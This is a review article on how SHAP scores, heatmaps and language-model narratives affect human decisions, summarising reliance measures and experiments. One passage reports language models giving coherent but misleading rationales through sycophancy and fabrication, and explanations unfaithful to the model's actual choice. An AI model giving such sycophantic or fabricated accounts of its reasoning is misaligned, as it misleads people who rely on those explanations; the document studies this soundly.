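# Narrative and feature-importance explanations as aids to human decisions

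## What the two kinds of explanation are and how their effect on decisions is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system makes a prediction about a case, and a person who sees that prediction makes the decision. For example, a doctor may see a patient's risk score, or a loan officer may see a forecast that an applicant will default. The models that make these predictions are often too complex for anyone to follow step by step, so developers attach an explanation, hoping people will then accept the correct predictions and reject the wrong ones.

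A feature-importance explanation scores how much each input (a column in a table, a word, a region of an image) contributed to a model's prediction. A narrative explanation gives the reasons for the prediction in a few sentences. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have made narratives easy to produce. Interest in narratives has grown partly because people shown importance scores have often made no more accurate decisions than people shown only the prediction. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that most readers cannot make sense of a chart of scores and that prose would fix this. Others expect narratives to have the same limits as scores but be more persuasive. Still others think the format matters less than whether the reader can use the explanation to check the prediction.

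### One prediction, explained twice

In an invented example, a teacher has to judge whether a student, Lena, will pass a course. A model estimates her chance of passing at 42%, so it predicts that she will fail. It uses three inputs: Lena has failed two classes before, has missed fourteen days of school, and studies more than ten hours a week.

The best-known way to score those inputs is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value. That value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP the players are the input features, and the payout is the distance between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this case. Feature *i* receives

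φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and S is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's expected prediction given only the features in S. The right-hand bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when feature *i* joins the group. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. A feature's score is thus the average change in the prediction when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orderings.

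The order matters because features interact. Suppose the expected prediction with nothing known about Lena, called the base value, is 70%. Her earlier failures alone lower it to 50%, her absences alone to 64%, and the two together to 36%. The failures therefore lower the prediction by 20 points if they are added before the absences and by 28 points if they are added after. The failures come first in half of the orderings, so their score is the average, −24. The absences lower the prediction by 6 or 14 points, so their score is −10. Study time adds 6 points wherever it comes in the order.

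| Lena's prediction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Base value | 70 |
| Two earlier failures | −24 |
| Fourteen absences | −10 |
| More than ten hours of study a week | +6 |
| Predicted chance of passing | 42 |

The contributions always add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, and they proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that combine it with two other properties. A missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that the proof determines the scores only once someone has chosen v. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so "not knowing" Lena's absences means filling in plausible values and averaging the results. Those values can come from students who resemble her in the known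 features or from all students. If students who miss school also tend to have failed before, the two procedures will give Lena different scores, and both sets will be correctly computed Shapley values. Software usually also approximates the scores, because thirty inputs already make more than a billion groups.

For an image, the features can be patches of pixels. The method blanks out patches and records how the prediction changes. A saliency map shows the resulting scores as a heatmap over the picture.

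As a narrative, Lena's scores might read like this:

*The model predicts that Lena will fail the course. The main reason is that she has failed two classes before. Her fourteen absences lower her chances further. She studies more than ten hours a week, which counts in her favour, but not by enough to make up for the rest.*

The prose keeps the ranking and direction of each score but replaces the sizes with "main reason" and "further". A teacher who reads only the prose therefore cannot tell that the failures counted more than twice as much as the absences.

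### Where a narrative gets its content

Lena's narrative restates scores. Other narratives look much the same but are not based on any scores. They differ from Lena's in how much information about the predicting model could have reached the text.

An attribution-based narrative is text that a language model writes from importance scores for another model. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a typical method to explain a model that forecasts a household's electricity use. They gave the language model the setting, the forecasting model's track record, the forecast, the input values and the SHAP values in order of size, and limited the answer to six bullet points and 200 words. Such a narrative can convey no more about the forecasting model's reasons than the scores do. In Lena's case, the −24 doesn't show that her failures take off 20 or 28 points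 depending on her absences, and no text written from that score can recover this. The language model can also add plausible claims that the scores don't support, such as that missed lessons leave gaps in a student's knowledge.

A language model can also make the prediction itself and write its own rationale, a narrative that isn't based on feature-importance scores. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o descriptions of real secondary-school students and had it predict whether each would pass or fail, then explain its answer. Because the same network produces both the prediction and the explanation, the explanation could in principle reflect the real grounds for the prediction. How often it does is disputed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, describes genuine introspection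 as unlikely. It notes that language models produce coherent but misleading rationales through sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), fabrication and bias, and that the same model can give a different answer and explanation when run again on the same input.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. To test it, they showed an observer a model's answer on one case and asked the observer to predict its answer on another that differed in at most two features, once with the model's explanation and once without. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests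 that a model's own explanation contains information that other models cannot supply.

In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led every observer to the wrong guess. In one such case, GPT-5.2 faced a traffic dilemma and let the car drive on into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but when the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. The observers were also language models, so it is an open question how much the explanations would help human readers.

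The least informed kind of rationale comes from a second model, which receives only the case and the prediction and has to justify the prediction. It can explain why someone might expect Lena to fail, and it would probably mention her earlier failures, because almost anyone would. If the predicting model had relied on the distance between her home and the school, the rationale would match that only by luck. If the prediction had been "pass", the second model could have written just as fluently about her study hours. Such a rationale may contain true and useful facts about students, but it gives a teacher no evidence of how the prediction was made.

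### What experiments measure

Studies of explanations report many outcomes under overlapping names.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Share of final decisions that turn out correct |
| Reliance | Share of cases in which the person's decision follows the AI's prediction |
| Over-reliance | Following the AI when it is wrong |
| Under-reliance | Departing from the AI when it is right |
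| Selective reliance | Following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong |
| Complementary performance | Accuracy of person and AI together that exceeds that of either alone |
| Confidence calibration | How closely a person's stated confidence tracks their accuracy |
| Response time | Time from the display of the advice to the decision |
| Understanding | How well a person grasps the model's behaviour, for instance by predicting its output on a new case |
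| Trust and satisfaction | The person's ratings of the system or the explanation |
| Acceptance | Stated willingness to use the system or its advice |

People confuse trust and reliance more often than any other pair of terms. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what someone does with its advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that neither requires the other. For example, a teacher in a hurry may follow a model that she distrusts. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a count of decisions as a measure of reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and reached the same conclusion, adding that a person may express high trust in a system only because it tends to agree with them.

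Even the behavioural measures need careful interpretation. Most studies count over-reliance case by case, but Schoeffer and colleagues also use the term for how often a person follows advice overall, so someone who follows 80% of the advice from a system that is 70% accurate is over-relying. Response time depends on when timing starts. Marusich and colleagues showed their narratives word by word and started timing only when the last word had appeared, so their measure excludes any reading people did before then.

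A harder problem is that agreement may be coincidence. If the teacher already expected Lena to fail, her decision matches the model's prediction without depending on it. Many experimenters deal with this by asking for one decision before they show the advice and another afterwards; 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did so at least in part. They can then look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which someone who was wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer, and relative self-reliance is the share in which someone who was right at first kept that answer despite incorrect advice. A simpler measure, the switch fraction, is the share of first decisions that people change, for better or worse.

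Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in the two-step design may anchor on their first answer, and that the design differs from much real work, where the advice is on the screen from the start and people make no independent judgement before seeing it.

### Why the comparison group should see the prediction

An explanation is shown together with a prediction, so any improvement in decisions may come entirely from the prediction. Suppose that teachers judge 60% of students correctly on their own, 68% when they see the model's predictions, and 68% when they see both predictions and explanations (the numbers are invented). A study that compared only the first and last groups would report a gain of eight percentage points from "explainable AI", even though the explanations contributed none of it.

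The right baseline is therefore the prediction-alone condition, in which people see the same cases and predictions without an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) treats an explanation as a piece of information and defines its value as the improvement in expected performance when a decision-maker who has the case and the prediction also receives the explanation. To estimate that effect, experimenters should randomly assign people to the two conditions and keep everything else the same, including whether they see how confident the model is.

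Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and knows how cases relate to outcomes gains nothing from an explanation computed from the case and the prediction, because the explanation contains no new information. Anyone who expects explanations to help therefore assumes that people fail to use some of the information in front of them and that the explanation will help them use it. That assumption is reasonable, but the most any explanation can add is the gap between what people achieve with the prediction alone and what an ideal reasoner would achieve from the same case. When the details of a case are only weakly related to the outcome, neither format can help much.

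### From reliance to accuracy

For a decision with two options, such as pass or fail, reliance and AI accuracy together fix decision accuracy. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r1* the person's rate of following it in those cases, and *r0* the rate of following it when it is wrong. There are two ways to end up correct. The AI is right and the person follows, which happens in *p·r1* of all cases. Or the AI is wrong and the person departs from it, which happens in (1 − *p*)(1 − *r0*) of all cases and always gives the right answer, because only one other option exists. Hence

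A = p·r1 + (1 − p)(1 − r0)

With three or more options the second term shrinks, since a person can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

In a hypothetical example, *p* is 0.7, close to the 67% to 69% that GPT-4o achieved on the student records used by Marusich and colleagues. A teacher who sees only the prediction follows it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. The example considers two ways an explanation could change her behaviour.

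| At p = 0.7 | r1 | r0 | Overall reliance | r1 − r0 (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 80% | 60% | 74% | 20 | 68% |
| Both rates rise 10 points | 90% | 70% | 84% | 20 | 72% |
| r1 rises 3 points, r0 rises 7 | 83% | 67% | 78.2% | 16 | 68% |

When both rates rise by ten points, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. The teacher improves because she follows the AI more often and it is usually right, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Her accuracy now exceeds the AI's own 70%, which would count as complementary performance if she scores below 72% unaided. When *r1* rises by three points and *r0* by seven, accuracy changes by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0 points. Her selective reliance has worsened, but a study that reported only accuracy would not show it.

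*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes the same distinction. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation and treats the ability to tell cases apart separately. Reliance alone is a weak indicator of accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a person who follows seven out of ten recommendations from an AI that is right seven times out of ten. The person's accuracy can range from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they follow.

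For people who cannot tell right advice from wrong, each extra percentage point of reliance adds 2*p* − 1 points of accuracy, where *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right. The same is true whenever *r1* and *r0*, the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice, rise by the same amount. Results therefore depend on the cases the experimenter chooses. If an explanation makes people follow the AI ten points more often whether it is right or wrong, accuracy rises by eight points in a study where the AI is right 90% of the time, by four points where it is right 70% of the time, and not at all where it is right half the time.

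## How feature-importance explanations have done in decision experiments

Most of the experiments that compare explanations with a prediction alone appeared between 2018 and 2024. They mainly used image classifiers, early language models and statistical models of tabular data. Newer systems have surpassed many of these, so the accuracy results are out of date. The differences between groups are probably less dated, because how people respond to a chart of scores or a heatmap depends on the people as well as the model.

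By early 2020, the results had disappointed researchers who hoped explanations would improve decisions. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, reviewed experiments on apartment prices, fake reviews, toxic comments and reoffending. They knew of none in which explanations had significantly improved accuracy, except where people had simply come to trust a model more accurate than they were. They suggested trying other kinds of explanation, including examples and natural language.

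In many of the early successes, the AI was already more accurate than the people it helped. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone judged 51.1% of reviews correctly, the AI alone judged 87.0% correctly, and people with the AI's help reached 74.6%. The help made people more accurate, but a website that cared only about accuracy should have left the decision to the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) collected eight such experiments, and in all eight the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. When the AI is that far ahead, people tend to become more accurate simply by agreeing with it more often.

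### An AI no more accurate than the people it advises

Bansal and colleagues removed that lead by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that nobody could do especially well by copying it. Matched accuracy also leaves more room for complementary performance, because two equally accurate partners who make different mistakes can catch each other's. A much stronger AI may be right almost everywhere that people are right, which leaves them little to correct. If explanations help people tell good advice from bad, the benefit should be easiest to see under these matched conditions.

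The participants were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. Others answered multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after screening. Those who judged reviews earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right. The AI was right 84% of the time, so copying it would not earn them the bonus.

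The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. In the review tasks, the explanation groups also saw highlighted words. The highlights came from LIME, a method that scores inputs by fitting a simple model to the AI's behaviour around one case. One group saw only the words that supported the AI's answer, and another saw the words for both answers. A third group saw an adaptive display, with the words for both answers when the AI's confidence was low and only those for the AI's answer otherwise.

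| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People alone, in pilot studies | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Cases the AI got wrong | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Effect of explaining the AI's answer, all cases | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect when the AI was wrong | Lower accuracy | 5% higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |

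On beer reviews in the main study, unassisted people got 82% right, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. People with the AI's help also did better than either people or the AI alone on the other two tasks. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy in any task compared with showing just the answer and confidence. On beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 88% when people also saw highlights for the AI's answer.

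On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which left their average accuracy unchanged. The AI judged 42 beer reviews correctly and 8 incorrectly, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 cancels a loss of about five points on the 8.

The book-review results complicate this account, because explanations helped people there when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to discount the AI after seeing it make obvious mistakes. Everyone saw the same cases, so each result for a mistaken AI is based on only seven or eight items. A different handful of mistakes might have given a different result, so the evidence that explanations increase over-reliance is weaker than one would expect from the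 number of participants.

With the adaptive display, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, as the designers intended. But rejecting doubtful advice helps only if the person then finds the right answer, and final accuracy did not significantly improve.

To test whether the automatic highlights were just poor explanations, one of the researchers hand-picked a short, convincing phrase for each side of every review. In the adaptive display, these phrases did no better than LIME's highlights on either set of reviews. For the LSAT, no automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so the researchers wrote them all in prose of at most two sentences. They condensed a test-preparation book's explanations for correct answers and made up supporting arguments in the same style for wrong ones. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants therefore read a competent argument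 for it. These texts, which resemble the rationales that a second model writes, also did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

Participants were more likely to find the AI's assistance useful when it came with human-written explanations, even though the explanations had not improved their decisions. In the beer task, 70% of those who saw the explanations called the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. On the LSAT, the shares were 63% and 45%.

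### Rules and visible coefficients

Explanations closely related to importance scores have had similar results. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) explained predictions with if-then rules called anchors. An anchor names a few features that are enough to keep the prediction the same even if the others change. For the student Lena, it might read "two failed classes and more than ten absences, therefore fail". Anchors give no scores, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about feature importance.

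The 300 participants, again crowd workers, predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person had a high income. Each group of 50 received no AI help, an AI prediction, or an AI prediction with a rule. Each person judged 50 cases and learned the correct answer after every one. The AI was right about 69% of the time on reoffending and 84% on income.

On income, people in both AI groups were significantly more accurate than people without AI, but adding the rule to the prediction made no significant difference. On reoffending, people working alone were 63.7% accurate, and neither the prediction nor the rule improved on that significantly. People showed some selective reliance, but the rules did not improve it. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI advice were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

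Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-alone group, the income result would have looked like a success for explainable AI. They also say that low statistical power does not explain the lack of an effect. That goes a little too far, because they planned the experiment to detect a medium-sized effect and could have missed a gain of two or three points.

A linear model's coefficients show people its whole method. If each bathroom adds $350,000 to an apartment's predicted price, the importance score for bathrooms is $350,000 times the difference between the apartment's number of bathrooms and the average. (This holds for the version of SHAP that fills in missing inputs from all apartments.) Coefficients therefore contain much of what an importance chart would show. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018)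 tested whether seeing coefficients helps people, in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 crowd workers.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, from a model that explained 82% of the variation in prices. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, and others saw the model as a black box. The model appeared to use two features for some participants and eight for others.

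People who saw a two-feature model with its coefficients became better at guessing what the model would predict. But in their own estimates for ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had an eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, since people with any version of the model did better than those without one but worse than the model alone.

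The experimenters also included two apartments that the model overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's coefficients, including the one for bathrooms, corrected this error less than people who could not. The result recurred in a second experiment with prices scaled down to the American median.

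In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and visible coefficients did not make them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, without those earlier estimates, visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model, but a message pointing out the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference. Either of these short changes to the procedure was enough to prevent the harm. The harm also appeared only with a few strange apartments, some of which the researchers invented. The more general finding is that visible coefficients did not help people with ordinary apartments.

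### Heatmaps compared with similar examples

Saliency maps show feature importance as a picture, which a person can take in faster than a table. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested them on 320 members of the public. Each person saw an image, the label an AI had given it and the AI's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some images showed everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Others showed dogs, which the AI had to sort into 120 breeds.

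The comparison group saw no explanation. Two groups saw heatmaps from standard methods, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation. Another group saw a heatmap from a program that finds the main object in a picture and does not use the AI's decision. The last group saw the three training images with the same label that were most similar to the new image in the AI network's internal representation. The test sets mixed images the AI had labelled correctly, images it had mislabelled, and adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the AI fail.

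| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people were most accurate with the similar images, and significantly more accurate than with GradCAM or the main-object heatmap. On the dogs, people were significantly less accurate with either the similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with confidence alone. The altered dog pictures were especially difficult, and every explanation tended to make people accept the AI's wrong label for them. The heatmaps usually marked a large part of the dog's body rather than a feature that distinguishes one breed from another.

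These figures come from image sets with far more AI errors than normal use would produce, so Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered images to match how often easy and hard cases occur in the full collections. Heatmaps look better on this calculation, and sometimes helped people more than the AI's prediction and confidence alone. On ImageNet, the AI alone was right in 80.8% of cases, people who saw its confidence in 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap in up to 88.8%.

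But people shown any of the three kinds of heatmap, including the one that ignored the AI's reasoning, scored roughly six to eight points above the AI alone. At least part of the benefit may therefore come from directing people's eyes to the main object, which requires no insight into the AI. On dogs, people shown confidence alone or heatmaps did worse than the AI's 81.1%, while people shown similar images reached 82.9%. Each condition had only a few dozen participants, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

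Nguyen and colleagues also ran a small test with eleven machine-learning researchers. The five who used GradCAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used similar images averaged 76.7%. Nobody in this test saw confidence alone, so it cannot show whether GradCAM helped or hurt.

Developers often judge heatmaps by how well they overlap with the object in the picture. On images that the AI had labelled correctly, this overlap had almost no relation to whether people decided correctly. The highest correlation was 0.22, for GradCAM on ImageNet, and the others were close to zero. A heatmap that overlaps well with the object may therefore not help people decide.

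### Fraud analysts and hospital clinicians

Crowd workers are easy to recruit, but most explanations are meant for people who know the work. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied three professional fraud analysts who decided whether to accept online card payments. A model already in use at the retailer gave each payment a risk score, and the analysts saw only payments with middling scores, where the model was least certain. They worked first with the payment details alone, then with the score as well, and finally with the score and the six features that had influenced it most.

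*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment a year later with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. The share of fraudulent payments was reduced from half to 15%, as in the real review queue. Analysts could now pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they could at work, and each condition used 500 payments instead of 200 or 300. The new experiment also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

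| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds per case | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Seconds per case | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
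| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, analysts' average accuracy was higher with each of the three explanation methods than with the score alone, by almost nine points with SHAP. None of these gains was statistically significant, though the researchers describe them as improvements in the abstract. They had chosen the number of payments to detect a difference of 15 points, so the experiment can neither establish nor rule out a gain of nine. Analysts were most accurate with no help from the model. Their accuracy fell when they were given the score, and the explanations recovered only part of that loss.

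In the follow-up, the score improved accuracy and saved almost 30 seconds per case. None of the explanations improved accuracy further, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts performed about as well with the random and irrelevant features as with the real explanations.

Accuracy is a poor measure for this task, however, because with 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than any group in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the possible revenue the analysts' mistakes would cost the shop. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value and a wrongly blocked sale as a loss of 0.8 times its value, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases would be worth three times as much. Analysts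 who used LIME had the highest accuracy and the largest loss, because they blocked fewer honest customers but caught only 39% of the fraud, compared with 49% for analysts who saw the score alone. The differences between the explanations and the score alone were not significant on either measure.

The analysts still felt more confident with explanations. They said they were certain of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Greater confidence should have led them to pass fewer cases to a senior colleague, but the number did not fall significantly. They could tell that something was wrong with the fake explanations and rated them much lower, but their decisions hardly changed.

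The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether the risk score helps, but neither showed that explanations improved on the score alone. With only three analysts, random assignment to groups wasn't possible in either experiment, so the analysts went through the conditions one after another. Practice, boredom and growing indifference to the explanations could all have affected the later results. Of the explanations in the second experiment, analysts saw SHAP first and the fake ones last, which may partly explain why they took longer with SHAP than with random features.

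A larger experiment with professionals, published in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested what happens when the model is systematically wrong. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps on the X-rays.

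The clinicians alone were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. This last difference, about two points, was not statistically significant, and the uncertainty ranges from a slight harm to a gain of about seven points. The heatmaps may therefore have helped somewhat against the biased predictions, but they clearly did not restore the accuracy that clinicians had without AI.

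### Experiments in which explanations helped

The strongest evidence in favour of feature importance comes from experiments with people who inspect images for a living. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) reports two preregistered experiments that compared an AI's assessment alone with the same assessment plus a heatmap. In the first, factory workers at Siemens looked for defects in electronic products, and in the second, radiologists looked for signs of disease in chest X-rays.

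Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding heatmaps improved the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 4.7. Both gains were statistically significant. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty cases and the accuracy on sound ones, so nobody can score well by calling everything sound. The participants in both experiments knew the job they were tested on.

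The results from Senoner and colleagues conflict less with the hospital experiment than it may seem. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps protect people from a model with a built-in bias, while Senoner and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people use a working model. When the clinicians in the hospital experiment used the standard model, their average accuracy was also slightly higher with heatmaps. The tasks also differ, because a defect or a lesion is often in one place where an inspector can look for it, while a clinician has to weigh the X-ray against symptoms and laboratory results.

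*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improves Human Decision-Making* (2024) reports a second favourable result. Leichtmann and colleagues built an artificial forest at an Austrian media art festival, where 328 visitors hunted for mushrooms with a tablet. An app identified each mushroom from a photograph, and the visitor decided whether it was edible and whether to pick it. Visitors who saw visual explanations along with the app's classification made better decisions on both questions than those who saw only the classification. An earlier online experiment by the same research group had found the same effect on decisions. The explanations improved decisions without significantly affecting trust or acceptance, the reverse of what happened with Bansal's reviews.

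The visitors saw heatmaps and example images together, so their success supports the combination but does not show how much the heatmaps contributed. The ImageNet results of Nguyen and colleagues give some reason to think that the examples accounted for a good part of that success.

### Better than no AI, or better than the prediction alone

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, report these two comparisons separately. In an early one, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schemmer and colleagues found that people with an AI and explanations performed significantly better than people without AI, but no better than people who saw only the AI's predictions. The field was still young, and the combined studies used different tasks and kinds of explanation, so the average result is weak evidence about any particular method.

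*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a much larger analysis, covering 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone, by 0.23. Complementary performance was therefore the exception, and whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. This last result comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had harder tasks or weaker models. That makes it less direct evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to see an explanation or not.

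Neither average rules out the gains that Senoner and colleagues found, because averaging over dozens of tasks where explanations have no effect can hide a benefit in visual inspection. Many of the experiments were also too small to detect an improvement of a few points. Overall, a prediction from a good model usually made people more accurate, but adding importance scores did not reliably raise accuracy further. The clearest exceptions involved heatmaps on images. Explanations did harm most clearly when the AI was wrong.

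## The view that narratives fix an unreadable format

The heatmaps that helped factory workers and radiologists were easy to use because they marked a spot to look at. A chart of SHAP values is harder to use, and some researchers think this explains many of the disappointing results. In their view, the scores contain useful information about a prediction, but most people can't get it out of the chart. If they are right, putting the same scores into good prose should improve decisions, and the poor record of charts is weak evidence against explanations in general.

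### What a reader has to work out from a chart

Suppose Lena's teacher sees a bar labelled −24 next to her two failed classes. To read it correctly, she has to know that the unit is percentage points, that the bars start from the model's average prediction of 70%, and that −24 is an average, not the amount Lena's chance would rise if she had never failed a class. Real models often use dozens of features, so the teacher would still have to decide which bars matter and combine them into a reason, which a narrative does for her.

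Miller (2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on philosophy and psychology to argue that explanations from AI should resemble the ones people give each other. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. They also explain selectively, citing one or two causes out of many. A full list of SHAP values is not selective, because every feature gets a score, however small. It compares a prediction only with the average prediction, but a teacher may want to know why Lena is predicted to fail when a classmate with a similar record is predicted to pass.

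Miller's argument only partly supports narratives. A language model can easily pick out the two or three largest scores, but scores computed against the average don't answer a question about the classmate, however good the wording.

Even specialists misread these charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use SHAP and another common interpretability tool, through sessions with 11 of them and a survey of 197. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Loan officers and teachers are unlikely to do better.

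The evidence from clinicians is less clear. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, on software for patients with the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians don't understand SHAP values well enough without an additional verbal explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, which reports interviews with cardiovascular professionals, the axis labels and units confused several participants at first. After a brief explanation, most called the chart intuitive, and many liked the coloured bars because they gave a quick overview. If a brief introduction is enough, training would solve the problem just as effectively as narratives would. But people who find a chart intuitive may still misread it, as Kaur's data scientists did.

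### Writing a narrative from scores

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, introduced a system called XAIstories, which uses GPT-4 to write the text. For tables of data, they trained models to predict whether a student would pass mathematics, whether a loan applicant was creditworthy, and whether a football team would have the man of the match. They computed SHAP values for each prediction and gave GPT-4 a prompt with four parts:

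1. A description of the data set, the outcome and every feature.
2. An explanation of SHAP, the predicted outcome, and whether the prediction had turned out to be correct.
3. A request for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction. GPT-4 had to use only the features with the largest scores, write no more than eight sentences and end with a summary.
4. A table with each feature's value and SHAP value.

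The second part would be impossible in real use, because nobody would know yet whether the prediction was correct. A writer who knows that a prediction failed can phrase the story more doubtfully, so these narratives may have been better guides than any a decision-maker could get.

For one student whom the model expected to fail, GPT-4 wrote that poor health could be affecting the student's ability to focus. It interpreted the student's extra maths classes as a sign of effort, and attributed the prediction to past failures, frequent absences and an active social life. The SHAP table contained a score for health but nothing about focus. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses such cause-and-effect links to distinguish a narrative from a description, which only restates the scores. A language model can go beyond its evidence when it adds these links. Five of the data scientists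 who reviewed the stories objected to such assumptions.

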